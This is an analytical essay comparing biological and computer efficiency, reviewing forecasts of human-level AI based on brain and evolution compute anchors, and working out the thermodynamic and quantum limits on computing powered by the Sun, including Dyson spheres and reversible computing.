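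A ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to add one amino acid to a protein, about 26 times the Landauer bound for 4.3 bits. Copying DNA is less efficient. The minimum for choosing one of four bases is 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and cells use about 165 times as much.

The factor of 26 depends on which steps are counted. Only two of the four ATP molecules go into joining the amino acids, and counting just those halves the factor to 13. Including the energy for making the RNA raises it from 26 to about 50. Efficiency also varies with cell size. The smallest bacteria spend most of their protein building on replacing damaged proteins, so they use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest bacteria. The cells of yeast and mammals are about as efficient as a single ribosome.

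In 2017 the best supercomputers used about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit operation as the Landauer bound. Chips have since improved, and an H100 uses about 10⁷ times the bound if an 8-bit operation erases 10 bits, as Forethought assumes. A ribosome is still about 500,000 times closer to its own minimum, although it can only make proteins.

The biosphere as a whole appears much less efficient than the ribosome because most sunlight never powers the copying of DNA. Centauri Dreams reports an estimate by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues that the biosphere computes only about ten times more efficiently than machines did in 2021. Dividing Laughlin's 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second by all the sunlight that reaches Earth gives about 2 × 10¹² per joule. An H100 already performs 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule of electricity, each involving many bit operations.

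Lloyd and Reilly also argue that cells are more efficient than computers, but one of their figures is wrong. They write that US data centres consume about half a terawatt, ten times the food energy of the country's inhabitants. Gurses gives 55 gigawatts for all the world's data centres in 2025, about a ninth of that, and Lloyd and Reilly themselves give about 100 gigawatts for all the world's computing in their notes. At 100 watts each, some 340 million Americans use 34 gigawatts of food energy, so even the world's data centres use less than twice as much. Lloyd and Reilly's estimates of bio-ops do not depend on the wrong figure.

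### Storage and communication

Computers may take longer to match the biosphere in memory than in operations. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, compare digital information with earlier innovations in how life stores and copies information, such as DNA and language. An article on Hilbert's website, *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature*, estimates that the internet's storage would match the information in all DNA in about 100 years. It puts the DNA total at about 10³⁷ bytes, which agrees with Landenmark and colleagues' count of base pairs at two bits each. The internet's storage was approaching 10²⁴ bytes and growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year.

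The arithmetic is right, because a gap of 10¹³ takes 89 years to close at 40 per cent a year and 114 years at 30 per cent. But 10²⁴ bytes is about 800 times the 10²² bits of memory the 2016 calculation gives for the world's computers. Starting from 10²² bits in 2016, memory would match the biosphere's DNA in about 2096 if it doubled every 18 months. At the 23 per cent annual growth that Hilbert and López measured between 1986 and 2007, it would take until about 2194.

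Almost all of this DNA consists of copies. A human body holds trillions of copies of nearly the same genome. Landenmark and colleagues count every copy because each organism uses its own DNA in its own surroundings, so even identical bacteria add to the information being processed. Counting every copy makes sense for processing but less so for storage, because an archive of the world's genetic information would need only one copy of each distinct sequence, and therefore far less memory.

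*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares how many bits per second living things and technology transmit. According to Popular Science's *Nature generates more data than the internet … for now*, technology would overtake the biosphere in around 90 years if its data traffic kept growing by 26 per cent a year. This implies that living things now transmit about a billion times as much data as technology. If growth slowed to 20 per cent a year, overtaking the biosphere would take 24 years longer.

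## What equal computing power implies about machine ability

Forecasters care about these dates mainly because they expect machines with the computing power of brains to be as capable as brains. Kurzweil, as cited in the 2016 calculation, believes that a singularity will follow shortly after computers match the combined computing power of all human brains.

### From equal operations to a singularity

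The mathematician I. J. Good and the writer Vernor Vinge noted that if humans can build something smarter than themselves, it can do the same, only faster. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and Vinge called it a singularity. Combining their idea with Moore's law gives an argument in four steps:

1. Computers perform as many operations per second as all human brains.
2. People find software that uses those operations about as well as brains do.
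3. Computers can then do all of humanity's mental work, including AI research.
4. They design better computers and software, which speed up the research further.

Extrapolating Moore's law supports only step 1. The 2016 inputs imply that the world's computers already had the computing power of a thousand brains that year, yet they could not do everything that one person could. Kurzweil allows some time for developing the software. In the Computerwoche timeline, machine intelligence matches the range and subtlety of human intelligence only in 2030, ten years after $1,000 buys a brain's computing power.

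A singularity in mathematics is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the function is the rate of progress. Exponential growth has no such point, because it gives a finite value for every date. Computing power C would have to grow faster than exponentially, for example as

dC/dt = kC², which gives C = C₀ / (1 − kC₀t).

This goes to infinity at t = 1/(kC₀). With a constant doubling time of 18 months, it never happens.

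If the singularity comes in the 2040s and machines take over AI research, it would be strange for computing power to keep doubling every 18 months until 2160. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, as he recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that AIs that think thousands of times faster than people could spend thousands of subjective years on chip design, so the trend should speed up. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs is what will keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky's objection seems stronger, at least until physical limits or factory construction slow progress.

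### Replaying evolution

Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it works, so a computer that could repeat evolution might produce intelligence even if nobody knew how to design it.

According to the 2016 calculation, the history of life took 10⁵⁰ molecular operations. A computer running at the solar limit of 10⁴⁸ bit writes per second would perform that many operations in 100 seconds, which is rounded to "a few minutes" in the text.

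This is far too short for a real simulation. The calculation allows only one bit write for each molecular step, and a simulation would also have to work out how proteins fold, how animals move and which of them survive. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of such estimates, one of which puts a molecular simulation of the whole Earth at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. At ten bit erasures per FLOP, that would take the same computer about 300,000 years.

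Simulating only nervous systems is much cheaper. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, estimated all the computing done by animals from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s:

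10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The neural count of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a billion times less than the molecular count. The rate of neural computation is 10⁸ times lower, because microbes and plants do most of the molecular copying and have no neurons. The remaining factor of ten comes from the shorter history of neurons. A computer at the solar limit could perform 10⁴¹ FLOP in about a millionth of a second.

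On the 2016 trend, the world's computers could perform 10⁴¹ operations in a year by about 2088, close to the date for the biosphere. If the extrapolation starts from the AI chips of late 2026, the date is about 2079.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in 2012. They thought a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to repeat a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year, depending mostly on how detailed each simulated neuron was. Over the year, that makes 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's figure.

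Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* questions whether such a figure is an upper bound. Simple games might be a sufficient environment for simulated animals, in which case the extra computation would be small. But nobody knows how simple an environment can be and still produce intelligence.

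Ahuja and Schmidt tried to bound the total using the energy Earth receives from the Sun. They got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the energy efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a whole body, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. But the method they describe should give a much higher bound. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10³³ joules over 10¹⁶ seconds, which would be nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Their bounds can hold only if their model leaves out nearly all of this energy.

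### What observers can learn from their own evolution

Evolution on Earth may also have produced intelligence by luck. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, everyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where it evolved, so our existence tells us little about the odds. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

With those odds, a programmer who repeated Earth's evolution would need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP in total. On the 2016 trend, that moves the date from 2088 to about 2118.

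Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence about how easily intelligence evolves that selection effects do not bias. Octopuses and crows evolved complex behaviour separately from our ancestors, which suggests that at least the steps they took are not extremely improbable. This is weaker evidence about steps that happened only once, in the lineage leading to humans. The conclusion also depends on how to reason about one's own existence. Some philosophers think that existing is evidence for theories with more observers, which favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily.

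An engineer has some advantages over evolution, such as selecting directly for intelligence and not having to wait for animals to grow up. These could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, so the evolution estimate could be too high as well as too low.

### The cost of training

Matching a brain's operations per second is enough to run a program as demanding as a brain. Finding the program takes extra computing, and in modern AI this mostly means training: adjusting a network's numerical settings, or parameters, on many examples. Cotra therefore estimated the total FLOP needed to train an AI with a transformative effect on the world using the methods of 2020:

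| Comparison with biology | Median FLOP for training |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime estimate begins with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because AI learned less efficiently than people. She then raised it to 10²⁸ FLOP because companies could already afford smaller amounts and had not produced such an AI.

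The horizon is the amount of experience an AI needs before it gets useful feedback. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons.

A transformative network would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience. In the short-horizon case, the median round of feedback takes 32 seconds, so 10³¹ FLOP is enough for about 3 × 10¹³ rounds. If each round takes a year, as in the long-horizon case, the same number of rounds requires about ten million times as much computation.

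The estimates span 13 orders of magnitude, or about 65 years of growth at the 2016 rate. Cotra combined them with forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, and estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Biology may be a poor guide even to the size of the network. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses individually. A much smaller model might therefore perform as well. On the other hand, natural selection penalizes extra neurons, which add weight and require food, but doesn't penalize taking a long time to evolve, so brains may be unusually compact for what they do.

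### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that no estimate of this kind can predict when human-level AI will arrive, because Moore's law covers only the available computing power. The date also depends on how much people know about building AI and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers first used 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this only because we know so little about how either produces intelligence.

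A computer performs each step faster than a brain does. A brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognizes something, and it compensates by doing many things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by simulating each in turn, but many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one. A computer may therefore be able to do more than a brain that performs the same number of operations per second.

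Yudkowsky also expects estimates based on today's methods to tend to be too high, because knowledge about AI rarely disappears and the computing power needed should therefore keep falling. He had likewise dismissed an earlier estimate of about 10⁴³ operations, based on evolution, because it assumed a method whose main appeal was that the user need not know how to design a mind.

In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers passed that level by then, but human-level AI did not arrive. This gives some support to the view that matching the brain's computing power is not enough to match its abilities.

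Cotra had already replied to part of this. Her calculation estimates when one expensive route to AI becomes affordable, and AI will come sooner if someone finds a cheaper route. On this reading, her estimate is a soft upper bound on AI's arrival date. Yudkowsky answers that it isn't a bound unless the expensive route works, and in 2021 he suspected that scaled-up versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4.

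That suspicion now looks doubtful, though later models also use new training methods, so they are not a clean test. The upper-bound reading holds up better than Cotra's median date. It still needs a sensible upper bound, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that nematodes account for over 90 per cent of the evolution estimate, although their computing did not affect how humans evolved. Removing them would lower the estimate at least tenfold, equivalent to only about five years of growth on the 2016 trend.

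*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that forecasts based on brains have a "surprisingly good track record", because in about 2000 Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Its own forecast instead uses AI's measured performance on tasks, which it considers better evidence of how much computing is needed.

### Better algorithms

Software progress weakens the link between operations and ability because the same hardware can do more each year. Cotra accounted for this by assuming that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Her main evidence came from image recognition, where by 2019 the best program needed 44 times less training computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because transformative AI would have to solve harder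 and less well-defined problems.

Yudkowsky tested the assumption against the past. It implied that the methods of 2006, given about 50 times the computing power, could match the AI of 2021. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with several layers.

Later data support him on the rate. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, where Cotra expected about 1.3 times. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected figures, a successor to Cotra's model predicts human-level AI in about 2030 instead of 2043.

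Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but one input was badly wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that recent progress owes much to letting models compute for longer before they answer, which is the kind of change in method Yudkowsky had in mind. They disagree about how new a method must be to count as a break with the past, but Cotra's forecast is off by about 20 years whichever view is right.

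Forethought estimates that software could eventually improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a future model would be trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, so matching a person's learning efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

At the 2016 rate, hardware would need 60 years to improve by as much. The estimate is rough and mainly concerns the cost of training, so running a trained model would not necessarily become 10¹² times cheaper. The estimate also depends on the assumed 10²⁹ FLOP. If 10²⁷ is enough for roughly human ability, the range falls to 7 to 13.

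### The record to late 2026

AI models now prove major open conjectures in mathematics and do a growing share of AI research. Yet the world's AI chips perform only about 10²³ 8-bit operations per second, a thousandth of the total that the 2016 calculation gave for all brains. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument for a singularity have therefore begun before step 1 is complete.

This is less surprising than it sounds. Very few people do research, so machines that help with it need to match only a small part of the total computing power of all human brains.

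The models also took far less computing to train than most of Cotra's comparisons suggest. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes Epoch AI estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and over 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, both from 2025. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. This is 1,000 times the computing in a human lifetime but a hundred-trillionth of the estimate for evolution.

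Cotra's estimates are for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, 10²⁷ FLOP now accomplish about as much as 10³⁰ FLOP did in 2020. That is above her lifetime estimate and a tenth of her estimate for a brain-sized network with a short horizon. If effective compute continued to grow 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the evolution estimate in about 2037, half a century earlier than under the 2016 trend. Spending cannot grow at its recent rate for that long, so 2037 is probably too early, but the comparison shows how much software and investment can change a date based on hardware alone.

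Ability has also grown unevenly. AI researchers often measure a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on the standard tests by the evaluation group METR. Redwood Research had expected it to be only about four times longer.

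## The thermodynamic limit of computing with sunlight

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times the power that reaches Earth as sunlight. Suppose that a computer captured all of it and erased bits at the Landauer bound. Its rate would be

erasures per second = L ÷ (kT ln 2),

where L is the Sun's power and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat. This rate is the solar limit. L and k are fixed, so the limit depends entirely on T, and T depends on the size of the radiator.

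### Radiator size and temperature

A computer turns all the energy it uses into heat, and a computer around the Sun would have to lose that heat as fast as sunlight arrived. It could not store the energy for long. In less than 1,000 years, the Sun emits enough energy to pull Jupiter apart atom by atom and throw the pieces out of the Solar System, according to a review of Dyson spheres by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020).

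In empty space, heat can leave only as radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is in kelvins. A sphere of radius R has an area of 4πR², so in a steady state

L = 4πR²σT⁴, which gives T⁴ = L ÷ (4πR²σ).

A sphere around the Sun with a radius of one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, has to radiate about 1,360 watts per square metre, which requires a temperature of 394 K (121 °C). At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's output can power at most 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. At Forethought's figure of ten erasures per FLOP, that is 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s, equal to the computing power of 10³¹ human brains by Carlsmith's central estimate.

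A sphere with a radius of 10,000 AU has 100 million times the area of one at 1 AU, so its temperature is 100 times lower, about 4 K. At that temperature, the limit is 10⁴⁹ bit erasures per second.

So the temperature falls only with the square root of the radius, and the limit grows with the fourth root of the radiator's area. Doubling the rate takes 16 times the radiator area, as Wright points out. To stay on the 2016 trend between the 1 AU and 10,000 AU figures, builders would have to multiply the area by 16 every 18 months for ten years.

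Refrigerating the processors does not reduce the heat that must be radiated per bit erased. If the processors run at a low temperature T_c and a heat pump carries their heat to a radiator at T_h, erasing a bit releases kT_c ln 2. Because the pump itself uses energy, even an ideal one delivers T_h/T_c times as much heat as it removes. The radiator must therefore emit kT_h ln 2 per bit, the same as if the processors were at the radiator's temperature.

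Radiation from the sky also limits how cold a sphere can get. Along with sunlight, the sphere absorbs the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe that has a temperature of 2.725 K. Gurses therefore replaces T⁴ in the formula with T⁴ − T_sky⁴. A sphere at 3 K then needs a radius of about 30,000 AU, nearly half a light-year, and a sphere at exactly the temperature of the sky would have to be infinitely large. Wright puts the minimum temperature near the Sun at about 4 K, based on all the radiation in interstellar space. With that minimum, the 10,000 AU sphere settles at about 4.7 K and performs about a sixth fewer erasures than it would without the background radiation.

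*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) makes two corrections to the formula. First, sunlight carries entropy, which the radiator must remove along with the entropy from erased bits. This leaves a fraction 1 − T/T_Sun of the radiator's capacity available for computing, where T_Sun is the Sun's surface temperature of about 5,800 K. At 1 AU the fraction is 93 per cent. Second, thermal radiation carries 4/3 as much entropy per joule as ordinary heat flow at the same temperature, which raises the limit by a third. The 2020 review omitted this factor. Together the corrections raise the 1 AU limit by about a quarter, equivalent to about six months of Moore's law.

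### Why published figures differ

Published estimates of how much computing the Sun's entire output could power differ by a factor of more than ten million, equivalent to 35 years of growth on the 2016 trend.

| Estimate | Heat given off at | Energy per operation (joules) | Operations per second | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury | not specified | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁴² | 2131 |
| Wright, 1 AU sphere | 390 K | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁴⁷ | 2155 |
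| 2016 calculation, as stated | 4 K | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁴⁸ | 2160 |
| 2016 calculation, from its own inputs | 4 K | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁴⁹ | 2165 |
| Wright, very large sphere | about 4 K | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁴⁹ | 2165 |
| Forum estimate | 2.73 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ | 2166 |

The lowest figure, Robert Bradbury's, is for a particular kind of machine. Bradbury, who wrote an influential proposal for computers around stars, assumed 10²⁶ watts and 10⁻¹⁶ joules per processor operation. Gurses traces the energy per operation to Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical computer made of sliding molecular rods. That energy is about 27,000 times the Landauer bound at 394 K. Bradbury's power figure is just over a quarter of the Sun's actual output. Together, these two differences account for the factor of 100,000 between Bradbury's figure and Wright's for 1 AU.

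Even Bradbury's machine is far ahead of present technology. H100s powered by the whole Sun would perform about 10³⁹ 8-bit operations per second. The 2016 trend reaches that rate in about 2116.

Wright's two figures differ only in temperature. The 2016 calculation uses a radius of 10,000 AU and a temperature of 4 K, which are consistent with each other, but these inputs give 9.9 × 10⁴⁸, not 10⁴⁸. The author may have kept only the exponent. The same text gives "about 10^92" for the number of bits the energy of the whole universe could write at 3 K, when the answer should be 3.5 × 10⁹². The stated solar limit of 10⁴⁸ would be right for a sphere with a radius of 100 AU and a temperature of 39 K.

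The forum estimate sets T equal to the temperature of the sky, which no sphere of finite size can reach. If we take its 2.73 K literally, as 0.005 K warmer than the sky, the sphere would need a radius of almost four light-years, most of the way to the nearest star.

The dates in the table start from 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2016 and treat each operation as one erasure. If we started instead from the AI chips of late 2026, with 10²³ 8-bit operations per second and ten erasures per operation, computers would reach 10⁴⁷ erasures per second in about 2141 and 10⁴⁹ in about 2151.

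### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury called his design a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. Nested shells of computers surround a star, and each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. This looks like an improvement, since heat that leaves one shell at 394 K could still do useful work in a colder one.

At the Landauer bound, however, the extra shells add nothing, as Wright showed in 2023. A shell that takes in radiation at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one can erase bits in proportion to 1/T_out − 1/T_in. With an inner shell at T₁ and an outer shell at T₂, the total is proportional to

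(1/T₁ − 1/T_Sun) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T_Sun.

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell alone could erase just as many bits. If the machinery that extracts energy from the light is less than ideal, adding an inner shell lowers the total.

Nesting does help computers that work far above the Landauer bound and use a fixed amount of energy per operation. Running cold does not reduce that energy, so how much they can compute depends on how much work they get from each joule of sunlight. One shell's work ends up as heat, and the next shell can turn most of that heat into work again. By Wright's formula, five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K can together do work equal to 3.6 times the Sun's output, while a single shell cannot exceed the Sun's output. Bradbury assumed a fixed energy per operation, so nesting would help that machine, but the gain equals less than three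 years of Moore's law.

Bradbury gave another reason for nesting shells in a 1999 message titled *Reversible computing & MBrains*. He argued that each shell should orbit as close to the star as its material can without melting, which shortens the delays between computers. Materials such as diamond, silicon and titanium carbide tolerate different temperatures, so building several shells makes better use of the elements in the Solar System. Wright's result is about energy and does not refute this argument.

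### The best design with limited material

The more material builders have, the larger and colder they can make the sphere. With only a little material, they should build close to the Sun, where each square metre catches more light. Up to very high temperatures, this outweighs the extra energy needed to erase a bit. By Wright's formula, the best place for a small ideal computer is about 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's centre, where its temperature would be about 4,300 K. Practical computers would melt there, so their best distance is the closest their components can survive.

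As builders add computers at that distance, the computers begin to shade one another, and eventually it is better to move the swarm outwards. If the computers follow random orbits, the best arrangement still allows some shading. Wright finds that the best orbital radius for such a swarm is about 70 per cent of the radius of a complete shell with the same total area.

Once the swarm catches most of the sunlight, doubling its mass adds only about 20 per cent to its computing rate. The material would have to come from dismantled planets, so Wright expects Dyson spheres to be small and hot. The 2020 review describes temperatures of 100 K or more as reasonable and very cold spheres as unlikely. The formula above gives a sphere at 100 K a radius of about 15 AU and a limit of 4 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, which the 2016 trend reaches in about 2158. A swarm that reaches the 10⁴⁹ figure is therefore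 physically possible but unlikely to be built.

### Computing without erasing bits

The solar limit applies only to erasures, and in 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can in principle avoid nearly all of them. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes a three-bit gate that makes this possible. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, this gate keeps its inputs, and applying it again restores all three bits.

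A computer built this way accumulates unneeded intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the design saves. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a solution in which the computer stores every intermediate result, outputs the answer, and then runs all its steps backwards until its memory returns to its starting state. The computer then uses energy only to set up the input and write the output.

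Some erasures remain because a computer has to clear memory before reusing it. Correcting errors also means discarding the information about what went wrong. Anders Sandberg adds perception, since a machine that keeps observing the world needs memory to store its observations.

The solar limit restricts how many bits a computer can erase per second, so a computer that erases one bit every n operations can perform n operations for each erasure the limit allows. With one erasure per million operations, a 1 AU sphere could perform 10⁵³ operations per second, and the 2016 trend would reach that in about 2185 instead of 2155. Nobody knows how large n could be in practice. Reversible circuits are also slow, so the sphere would need more of them.

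Gurses cites existing superconducting circuits that dissipate 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element at 4.2 K. That is half the Landauer bound at room temperature, but still about 35 times the bound at 4.2 K. On Earth, these circuits need refrigerators that use at least 70 watts to remove each watt of heat. With refrigeration included, circuits of this kind use 30 to 30,000 times the room-temperature bound. A sphere of 10,000 AU would already be about cold enough to run them without refrigeration.

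In the blog post *reversible*, Laughlin argues that reversible computing will matter long before anyone builds a Dyson sphere. By simple extrapolation, computing will use as much power within decades as Earth receives from sunlight. Laughlin concludes that economic growth beyond the next one or two decades probably depends on making reversible computing work at scale.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

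The universe is cooling as it expands, so the same energy will be able to erase more bits in the future. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will have cooled to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Waiting longer would bring no useful gain, because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation at that temperature. They suggest that advanced alien civilizations may be dormant until then, which would explain why we see no sign of them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

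Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that this argument assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the background radiation. The universe today contains a great deal of matter far from its maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer unwanted bits to that matter one for one. The temperature of the sky does not affect this exchange, so there is no reason to wait for the sky to cool.

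This seems right as physics. Sandberg and colleagues had themselves noted that an ordered store of something other than energy, such as the spins of particles, could be used for erasures. They thought that making such a store would take work unless it occurred naturally, and the reply is that such stores are plentiful in nature.

A computer as large as a Dyson sphere, though, would soon run out of ordinary matter in which to put its entropy. The Earth has about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each could take up one unwanted bit, a computer erasing 10⁴⁷ bits per second would use up the whole planet in 23 minutes. A black hole would be a much better place to put the entropy. One with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, and a computer that dropped all its waste heat into it could in principle erase more than 10⁵⁶ bits per second on the Sun's power. A different use for a black hole,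 mentioned in the 2016 calculation, is to drop it into the Sun to release energy faster.

The dispute does not affect the date of 2160, because waiting increases the total number of erasures that a given amount of energy can power, while the solar limit is a rate. Sunlight is also hard to store, and the Sun will burn out in billions of years, when the universe will have cooled only slightly. A civilization that wanted to wait would have to take the Sun apart and keep the hydrogen as fuel.

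### The quantum limit on speed

Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on how fast a computer can take any step, reversible or not. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most

2E ÷ πħ operations per second.

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" whose entire mass is available as energy. Its energy, given by E = mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total rate, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

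In a passage quoted in *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020), Lloyd calculates that a laptop would need 250 years of Moore's law to get there, but thinks the trend is highly unlikely to last that long.

One kilogram of matter could thus perform about 50 times as many operations per second as a 10,000 AU Dyson sphere could perform erasures. The comparison is misleading because E is energy that the computer contains, which a reversible computer can reuse for the next step. The solar limit concerns energy that the computer turns into heat and has to replace.

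Even the ultimate laptop needs a power supply, because it makes errors. To remain reliable, it would have to radiate away the bits that record them. At full speed, its contents would be a plasma at 590 million K, and a laptop-sized surface at that temperature can radiate about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. Radiating bits at that rate would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. The laptop would still overheat if it made more than about one error per ten billion operations. The same power could erase more than a million times as many bits if it were spread over a sphere of radius 1 AU at 394 K.

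Lloyd's more modest estimate for ordinary matter is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, assuming each atomic nucleus stores one bit. At that rate, ten thousand tonnes could match the 1 AU solar limit, a negligible mass compared with a planet's. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a kilogram would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Available power would therefore limit computers that erase bits long before the quantum limit on speed did.

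## Building collectors and radiators around the Sun

Computers on Earth could match human brains or the biosphere if they became efficient enough. But to reach the solar limit, builders would have to surround the Sun with collectors and radiators. To meet the 2160 date, they would have to do nearly all of the work in about 50 years.

### When computing outgrows Earth

Gurses puts humanity's total energy supply at 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, about 350 times the 55 gigawatts of electricity that data centres used in 2025. Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 9,000 times humanity's supply and three million times the data centres' electricity use.

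The amount of sunlight Earth receives limits computing on the planet even if the power comes from another source, such as fusion. Earth has to radiate away all the heat its computers give off, and adding as much heat as it receives from sunlight would warm the planet by at least 50 °C.

Centauri Dreams reports that in 2021 Laughlin, Adams and colleagues expected computing to need all of Earth's sunlight in roughly a century. Computers then used about 20 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ of that sunlight, so the estimate implies that their power use doubles about every four and a half years. In a later post, *reversible*, Laughlin shortened the century to "decades". Recent growth from 20 gigawatts in 2021 to 55 in 2025 supports the shorter estimate. It means a doubling every 2.7 years, though the two figures may not cover the same machines. At that rate data centres would use all of Earth's sunlight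 in about 2084.

Better efficiency can postpone the date, but only until computers reach the Landauer bound. At room temperature, all of Earth's sunlight could power at most 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures per second. The 2016 trend reaches that rate in about 2110. If we start instead from the AI chips of late 2026 and count ten erasures per operation, the trend reaches it in the mid-2090s. Irreversible computers would have to leave Earth by then to stay on the trend.

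In practice they would have to leave earlier, because nobody can use all the sunlight. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026) that solar panels covering all of Earth's land would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. That brings the limit forward by seven years. The panels and their wiring would require 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over five times the known reserves, and about 164 billion tonnes of iron, nearly twice the reserves.

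### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's output is 2 × 10¹³ times humanity's present energy supply, so matching it would take about 44 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take 66 years. At 2 per cent a year, which is closer to the growth of the world's energy supply in recent decades, it would take about 1,500 years.

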